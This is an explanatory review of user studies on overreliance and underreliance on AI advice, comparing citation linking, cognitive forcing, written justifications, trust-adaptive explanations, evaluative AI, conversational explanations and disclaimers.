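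The direction of cause is uncertain because the physicians rated the passages after seeing the system's answer, and those already convinced by the answer may have read the passages more generously. Chanda and colleagues did not vary the quality of the citations, and the figures for wrong answers come from only 48 decisions. No group saw answers without citations, so the rise in accuracy could have come from the answers, the passages or a second look at the question. Still, the physicians had all been shown the evidence and asked to assess it. Getting people to open a source is not enough if they can't tell a passage on the same topic from one that proves the claim.

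### Linking each claim to its evidence

One response is to link each claim to its exact evidence. Law, Li and colleagues (2026) did this for a chatbot's claims about website visits in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*. In their example, the chatbot reports that 31.3% of users abandon their sessions between adding an item to the cart and starting to pay. Hovering over the number shows that the analysis covers mobile visitors from South Africa, of whom 67.3% added an item and 36% reached the checkout. The 31.3% is the difference between these two figures, so it is a share of all these visitors. Among those who had added an item, 46.5% left before the checkout.

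Two experiments with 90 people each tested these citations. Each participant saw citations, the computer code behind the claims, or no explanation. When every claim was correct, people rated the claims as more accurate with citations than with no explanation. When some claims were wrong, people rated the wrong ones as less accurate with citations than with either code or no explanation.

This is the desired pattern, but there are reasons to interpret it with some caution. Participants rated accuracy but didn't use the data to make decisions. The prototype behind the second experiment also checks claims automatically and colours wrong ones red, so the lower ratings may partly reflect that warning rather than what people worked out from the steps. A system that missed an error would not give this warning.

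*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to academic writing. Its interface breaks a language model's answer and the underlying papers into separate claims, then matches them. It shows which claims in the answer have no support and which claims in the papers the answer leaves out. Readers of reasoning chains tend to miss such omissions. Twenty-six researchers edited text written by a language model, once with PaperTrail and once with ordinary citations.

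The participating researchers trusted the language model significantly less after using PaperTrail, but they did not change its text significantly more. Martin-Boyle and colleagues measured changes by edit distance, which counts the characters a writer inserts, deletes or replaces. They suggest that participants kept relying on the model's text because revising it was demanding and time was short. Edit distance is a limited measure, since correcting one wrong number takes a single keystroke and rewording a sound paragraph takes hundreds. But if people become more sceptical and still leave the text much as it was, readers of the finished paper benefit little.

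An older experiment found that the way a summary is linked to its source also affects how fast people work. *Towards Explainable AI* (2021) had people review legal summaries written by a neural network, with highlights in the original document showing where the summary came from. One kind of highlight used the network's attention scores, and the other marked wording shared by the summary and the document. People worked significantly faster with the attention highlights than with no highlights, but not with the shared-wording highlights. Participants also reported more trust in the network.

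They preferred the attention highlights partly because these helped them find material to add to the summary. Marks on wording shared with the summary are less useful for this, since they show what it already contains. The gains in speed and trust don't show that reviewers caught more errors. A reviewer who reads only the highlighted parts of a contract may finish sooner but miss a clause that the summary left out.

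### How often people check in real conversations

Participants in experiments know that someone will examine their answers. To study behaviour outside experiments, Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed 489,283 pairs of chatbot answers and user replies. The conversations came from two collections, one that people had shared publicly and one of ChatGPT conversations that people had agreed to let researchers use. A language model sorted the replies. In 368,644 pairs, the user was responding to a checkable claim or recommendation, and 28.7% of those replies questioned it. Some users asked for evidence or confirmation ("Are you sure?"), while others disputed the answer or offered a correction.

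This figure could understate checking because the records don't show whether someone clicked on a source or looked the answer up elsewhere. A user who did either and was satisfied would count as simply accepting the answer. The figure could also be too high, since the analysis leaves out answers that got no reply, including the last one in each conversation. Asking a chatbot whether it is sure is a weak check because the response comes from the same system. One person reviewed a sample of the replies that the language model had labelled as checking or challenging and agreed with about nine in ten of the labels, but this doesn't show how many such replies the model missed.

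The answers often gave users little to check. In 31.9% of the 368,644 cases, the chatbot referred to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33% of the answers contained a web address. Some users may have seen links that the saved conversations didn't preserve. But a phrase like "according to the official notice" can make a claim sound documented without giving the reader a way to find the notice.

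Biswas and Lin found that people were generally more likely to ask for support for an answer, and to dispute it, when it referred to an authority. This may be because such answers contain more claims to question. These requests and disputes were also concentrated in certain conversations, much as a minority of participants made most of the clicks in the experiment by Kim and colleagues.

A low rate of checking can be reasonable. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites research finding that almost 90% of the utterances in information-seeking conversations contain claims worth checking, which is more than users have time to verify. A user who questions 28.7% of answers could be well protected if those were the answers most likely to be wrong. Biswas and Lin did not assess which answers were correct, so the conversation records can't be used to tell whether users questioned the right ones.

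## Interfaces that change when and how explanations appear

Because users often skip explanations, some designers change the interaction around an explanation instead of rewriting it. For example, they may delay the AI's suggestion or require users to complete a step before accepting it.

### Answering first, waiting or asking

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three designs of this kind. They call these designs cognitive forcing, a term from medicine, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs interrupt a doctor's quick first judgement. They suspected that people form a general idea of how good the AI is and follow or ignore its suggestions out of habit, seldom weighing each explanation.

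The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates from a list of about ten, then chose a replacement with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour. A simulated AI found the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. Its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised and compared four possible replacements. When the AI was wrong, its explanation left out the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, which a careful reader could have noticed.

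In the ordinary interfaces, the suggestion and explanation appeared at once. One forcing design made people choose alone first, then let them change their choice after seeing the suggestion. Another made them wait 30 seconds, with a message that the AI was processing the image. A third showed the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

| Choice of ingredient to remove | No AI | Explanation shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
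|---|---|---|---|
| Right choice, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right choice when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance, and the three designs did not differ significantly. But when the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than those who had no AI. For the full decision, including the replacement, overreliance fell from 30% to 26%, a drop that could be due to chance.

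Forcing may also have increased underreliance. The AI was wrong on 3 of every 12 meals. A rough estimate from the overall scores is that, when the AI was right, people chose correctly 72% of the time with the ordinary interfaces and 67% with forcing. That drop would explain why overall accuracy hardly changed.

People rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). They trusted the system and wanted to use it only slightly less, and those differences were not significant. People who trusted or liked their interface more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong.

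Buçinca and colleagues also examined who benefited from forcing, using a short questionnaire on Need for Cognition, or how much someone enjoys demanding thought. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct decisions from 2% to 11% among high scorers and from 3% to 6% among low scorers, though the second increase could be due to chance. Both groups improved about equally at finding the right ingredient (from 8% to 29% for high scorers and from 9% to 26% for low scorers), so the evidence that forcing helps high scorers more comes mainly from the harder part of the task.

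The answer-first design is the familiar two-step procedure, so experiments that use it for every participant already include a mild form of cognitive forcing.

### Writing a reason before accepting

In *Think Before You Accept*, a September 2026 study, students spent 20 minutes drafting a proposal for a data analysis, then received eight suggestions from GPT-4.1 and had to explain their decisions about them. The researchers had the model make four of the suggestions flawed. One cited an invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references, another recommended an irrelevant data source, a third misinterpreted possible results, and the fourth proposed a structure unsuited to the task.

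In the main comparison, 65 students accepted or rejected each suggestion with a click, and 64 also wrote a brief justification for each decision.

| Suggestions accepted | Click only | Click and justification |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 65% | 41% |
| Sound | 81% | 86% |

Overreliance fell by 24 percentage points, while underreliance did not measurably change. The gap between acceptance rates for sound and flawed suggestions grew from 16 to 45 percentage points, so students had become better at telling the two apart.

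Requiring extra clicks alone did not seem to help. In a third group, students could accept all eight suggestions at once, and 32% did. Among students who had to click on each suggestion separately, 31% accepted all eight, compared with 16% of those who wrote justifications. All the students had seen a note that AI-generated content can include mistakes.

Among students who didn't accept every suggestion, the median decision time was 297 seconds with justifications and 121 without, or about 22 extra seconds per suggestion. The study can't show whether writing the justifications helped or whether the extra time did. Asking for reasons may also have hinted that some suggestions were bad, although general suspicion should have made students reject more sound suggestions too.

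Students sometimes rejected a flawed suggestion without seeing what was wrong with it. Of those who rejected the invented theory, only 14 mentioned a factual problem. Another 18 said just that it contradicted their hypothesis or was irrelevant to it. Those students might well have accepted an invented theory that supported their argument.

The result is encouraging for writing tools, but half the suggestions were flawed, a far higher share than a current model would normally produce. A writer who justifies dozens of mostly sound suggestions may soon start repeating the same few words, as some students did here. The researchers did not assess whether the revised proposals were better.

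### Responding to the user's trust

Writing a justification takes the same effort whether or not a user is already sceptical. *Adjust for Trust* describes a more selective interface that responds to the trust rating users give after each problem. The adaptive highlights in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues responded instead to the AI's confidence.

The approach is based on the assumption that people make different mistakes when their trust is very high than when it is very low. Without any intervention, doctors accepted 26% of a simulated AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust in it was high and 8% when their trust was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

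In the adaptive version, users who last rated their trust at 4 out of 10 or lower saw the AI's answer with a short argument for it, written by GPT-4o. Users who rated their trust at 9 or 10 saw reasons why the answer might be wrong. The researchers tested the two kinds of explanation separately and together, with doctors making diagnoses and laypeople answering science questions. In the separate tests, one comparison group never saw explanations and another always saw them.

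Compared with no explanations, supporting arguments reduced underreliance by 13% to 31% when trust was low, depending on the task and the AI. Reasons for doubt reduced overreliance by 10% to 23% when trust was high. In both cases, the sum of overreliance and underreliance also fell, so the drop in one error was not cancelled out by a rise in the other.

Showing explanations every time was less useful. Always showing supporting arguments made the doctors less accurate, perhaps because they saw too many persuasive arguments for wrong answers.

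A test with a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, had similar results on the science questions. With adaptive explanations, underreliance at low trust was 44.4% instead of 65.1%, and overreliance at high trust was 42.4% instead of 56.4%.

The researchers also tried delays without explanations. Making people with high trust wait 10 seconds before their final answer reduced their mistakes, because a pause gives them time to notice a problem. People with low trust saw a message saying that the AI was thinking, although it was doing no extra reasoning. This did not help, because a delay gives sceptical users no new reason to accept good advice.

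These comparisons are imperfect because the explanations could affect later trust ratings. The people who reported low trust in the adaptive group may therefore have differed from those who reported low trust in the comparison group.

The approach would also be hard to use in practice, because few products could tell users the right answer after every problem and then ask them to rate their trust. When the researchers tried to estimate trust from the record of decisions instead, none of their five methods reliably detected when trust was low or high. Even with a perfect estimate, low trust might be justified, and presenting a stronger case for the AI's suggestion whenever someone doubts it could then do harm.

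### Evidence without a recommendation

Another approach is to make no suggestion. In the evaluative AI framework, which Tim Miller proposed in 2023, the system presents evidence for and against each option, and the user chooses which options to examine and makes the decision.

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) tested part of this idea with 375 people in Germany. Each participant saw 20 characteristics of four people, such as age and education, and estimated the probability that each person earned more than the median income. The AI was a logistic regression, and its evidence was SHAP scores, shown as bar charts and text. In the evaluative version, one button opened the evidence for a high income and another the evidence against it.

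The study measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower scores are better. Someone who always answered 50% would score 0.25, and the AI scored 0.178.

| What people saw | Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
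| Evidence behind buttons (evaluative AI) | 0.230 | 52 |

The evaluative version had the worst average accuracy, but the differences could be due to chance (p = 0.154). Ratings of mental effort did not differ significantly either. Overreliance and underreliance are undefined for the evaluative version because people had no recommendation to accept or reject.

Only 63% of the people with buttons opened both kinds of evidence every time. When people described how they had decided, 92% of those without AI mentioned at least one of the 20 characteristics, compared with 51% to 66% of those with some form of AI. Evidence may therefore replace some of people's own thinking even without a recommendation.

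Even when the interface removes the recommendation, a user can often guess it by comparing the SHAP bars for and against a high income. If the model is wrong, the evidence it shows will usually favor the wrong answer too.

According to Kornowicz, people in an earlier experiment by Le and colleagues classified house prices more accurately with evidence for several options, and took no longer. That experiment showed some evidence by default and had 12 tasks instead of four. These differences could explain the better result, but so could chance, since four estimates per person are a noisy measure of accuracy.

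A related design has users inspect the retrieved evidence before they see the answer. *VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes one for food scientists who question a language model connected to a database of foods, chemicals and diseases. Users can also correct the retrieval and generate a new answer.

In an earlier version with an ordinary chat window, someone could ask why spinach is good for gout without noticing that the system had searched for gout but not spinach. Six researchers used the new version to trace some mistakes back to the evidence, but the study did not measure how often they accepted wrong answers. The study also found that users cannot detect a missing fact they don't already know.

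### Explanations in a conversation

A chat interface lets users ask for the explanation they want, which might get them to engage with it more. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 306 people who judged ten loan applications. Participants answered alone first, then saw advice from an AI that was right on 70% of the applications.

One group saw only the advice. Another had a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including SHAP scores and the smallest change that would reverse the decision. A third group got the same explanations through a chat with ready-made questions. A fourth used an evaluative chat that steered them to compare the features they had considered important with those the AI used. The last group could type any question to a GPT-4-based assistant, which chose explanations and put them into words.

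The underreliance and overreliance figures in the table come from RAIR and RSR.

| Interface | Underreliance | Overreliance | Accuracy | Minutes in the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 65% | 43% | 62% | 22 |
| Dashboard | 50% | 71% | 65% | 34 |
| Chat with set questions | 40% | 77% | 67% | 52 |
| Evaluative chat | 48% | 74% | 64% | 45 |
| GPT-4 chat | 52% | 89% | 63% | 62 |

Every form of explanation significantly increased overreliance. Only the chat with set questions significantly reduced underreliance, and accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. The GPT-4 assistant led to significantly more overreliance than the dashboard, although the researchers added that group as a follow-up. The assistant's users were also the worst at identifying the features that most influenced the AI.

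People with the GPT-4 chat spent almost three times as long in the study as people who saw only the advice, but they gave up nearly all of their correct answers when the AI disagreed. They spent the extra time hearing more about the AI's reasons, whereas students in the writing study spent it judging each suggestion.

He and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand something better than they do. Participants who used the dashboard or either of the chats with set questions did rate the AI as more understandable and predictable than those who saw only its advice. A smoother conversation may strengthen this impression without helping people find the AI's mistakes.

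### Disclaimers, highlights and implied answers

Simpler changes to a language model's answer can make people more careful. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested three such changes with 400 people. Participants answered two difficult reasoning questions from the US Law School Admission Test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They answered alone, then saw GPT-4o's advice and answered again. Half of the advice on the reasoning questions was wrong.

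The comparison group saw an ordinary answer with an explanation. A second group saw the same thing, followed by a reminder to verify it. For a third group, the interface shaded words pink if the model had given them a probability below about 61%, and red if below about 37%. The last group saw an argument or calculation without the final answer, which they had to work out themselves.

On the law-school questions, people who saw the disclaimer had lower overreliance and underreliance than the comparison group. The disclaimer was the only change that significantly improved appropriate reliance on either task. The highlights and the implied answers significantly reduced overreliance. People who saw them also followed less of the good advice, but that decrease could be due to chance.

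None of the changes improved appropriate reliance on the bean estimates. Bo and colleagues measured how far people moved towards the advice:

**weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advised estimate − first estimate)**

A person who moves from 400 to 500 after advice of 600 has moved halfway towards the advice, which gives a weight of 0.5. With implied answers, people were better at resisting bad advice. But when the researchers counted any movement towards the advice as reliance, they found that people with implied answers also ignored more good advice. Highlights made people less likely to adopt good advice in full.

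People took significantly longer with implied answers, and highlights lowered their opinion of the advice. In some conditions, their confidence also rose more after they wrongly followed or rejected the advice than after they chose correctly.

The disclaimer's success is surprising, since the same reminder appeared every time and so couldn't help people identify which advice to doubt. The result is also based on two questions, and users may stop noticing a warning they see every day. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) found in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed.

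### More cautious or better at judging

Overreliance can fall because people get better at spotting wrong advice or only because they accept less advice overall. In an invented example, someone disagrees with an AI 200 times, and the AI is right in 100 of those cases. The table compares a warning that makes the person reject more advice with a display that helps them recognise wrong advice.

| | Good advice followed | Bad advice followed | Right choices |
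|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 80 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 120 of 200 |
| More cautious | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 120 of 200 |
| Better at judging | 80 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 150 of 200 |

Both changes halve overreliance, but greater caution also raises underreliance from 20% to 50% and leaves the number of right choices unchanged. If the advice were good in 180 of the 200 cases, the same caution would reduce the number of right choices from 152 to 104. The extra caution could still be worthwhile if accepting bad advice did much more harm than rejecting good advice, as it might in medicine.

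Even a score for appropriate reliance can rise merely because people become more cautious. Bo and colleagues divide the rate at which people follow good advice by the rate at which they follow bad advice. In the example, greater caution raises this ratio from 1.33 to 1.67 without increasing the number of right choices. The disclaimer result is more convincing because both kinds of mistake became less common.

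The written justifications come closest to the last row of the table, because students rejected more flawed suggestions and kept accepting the sound ones. Telling users where an AI tends to fail may have a similar effect. According to Blanchard and colleagues, such descriptions improved error checking and appropriate reliance in three kinds of task, but a general warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice.
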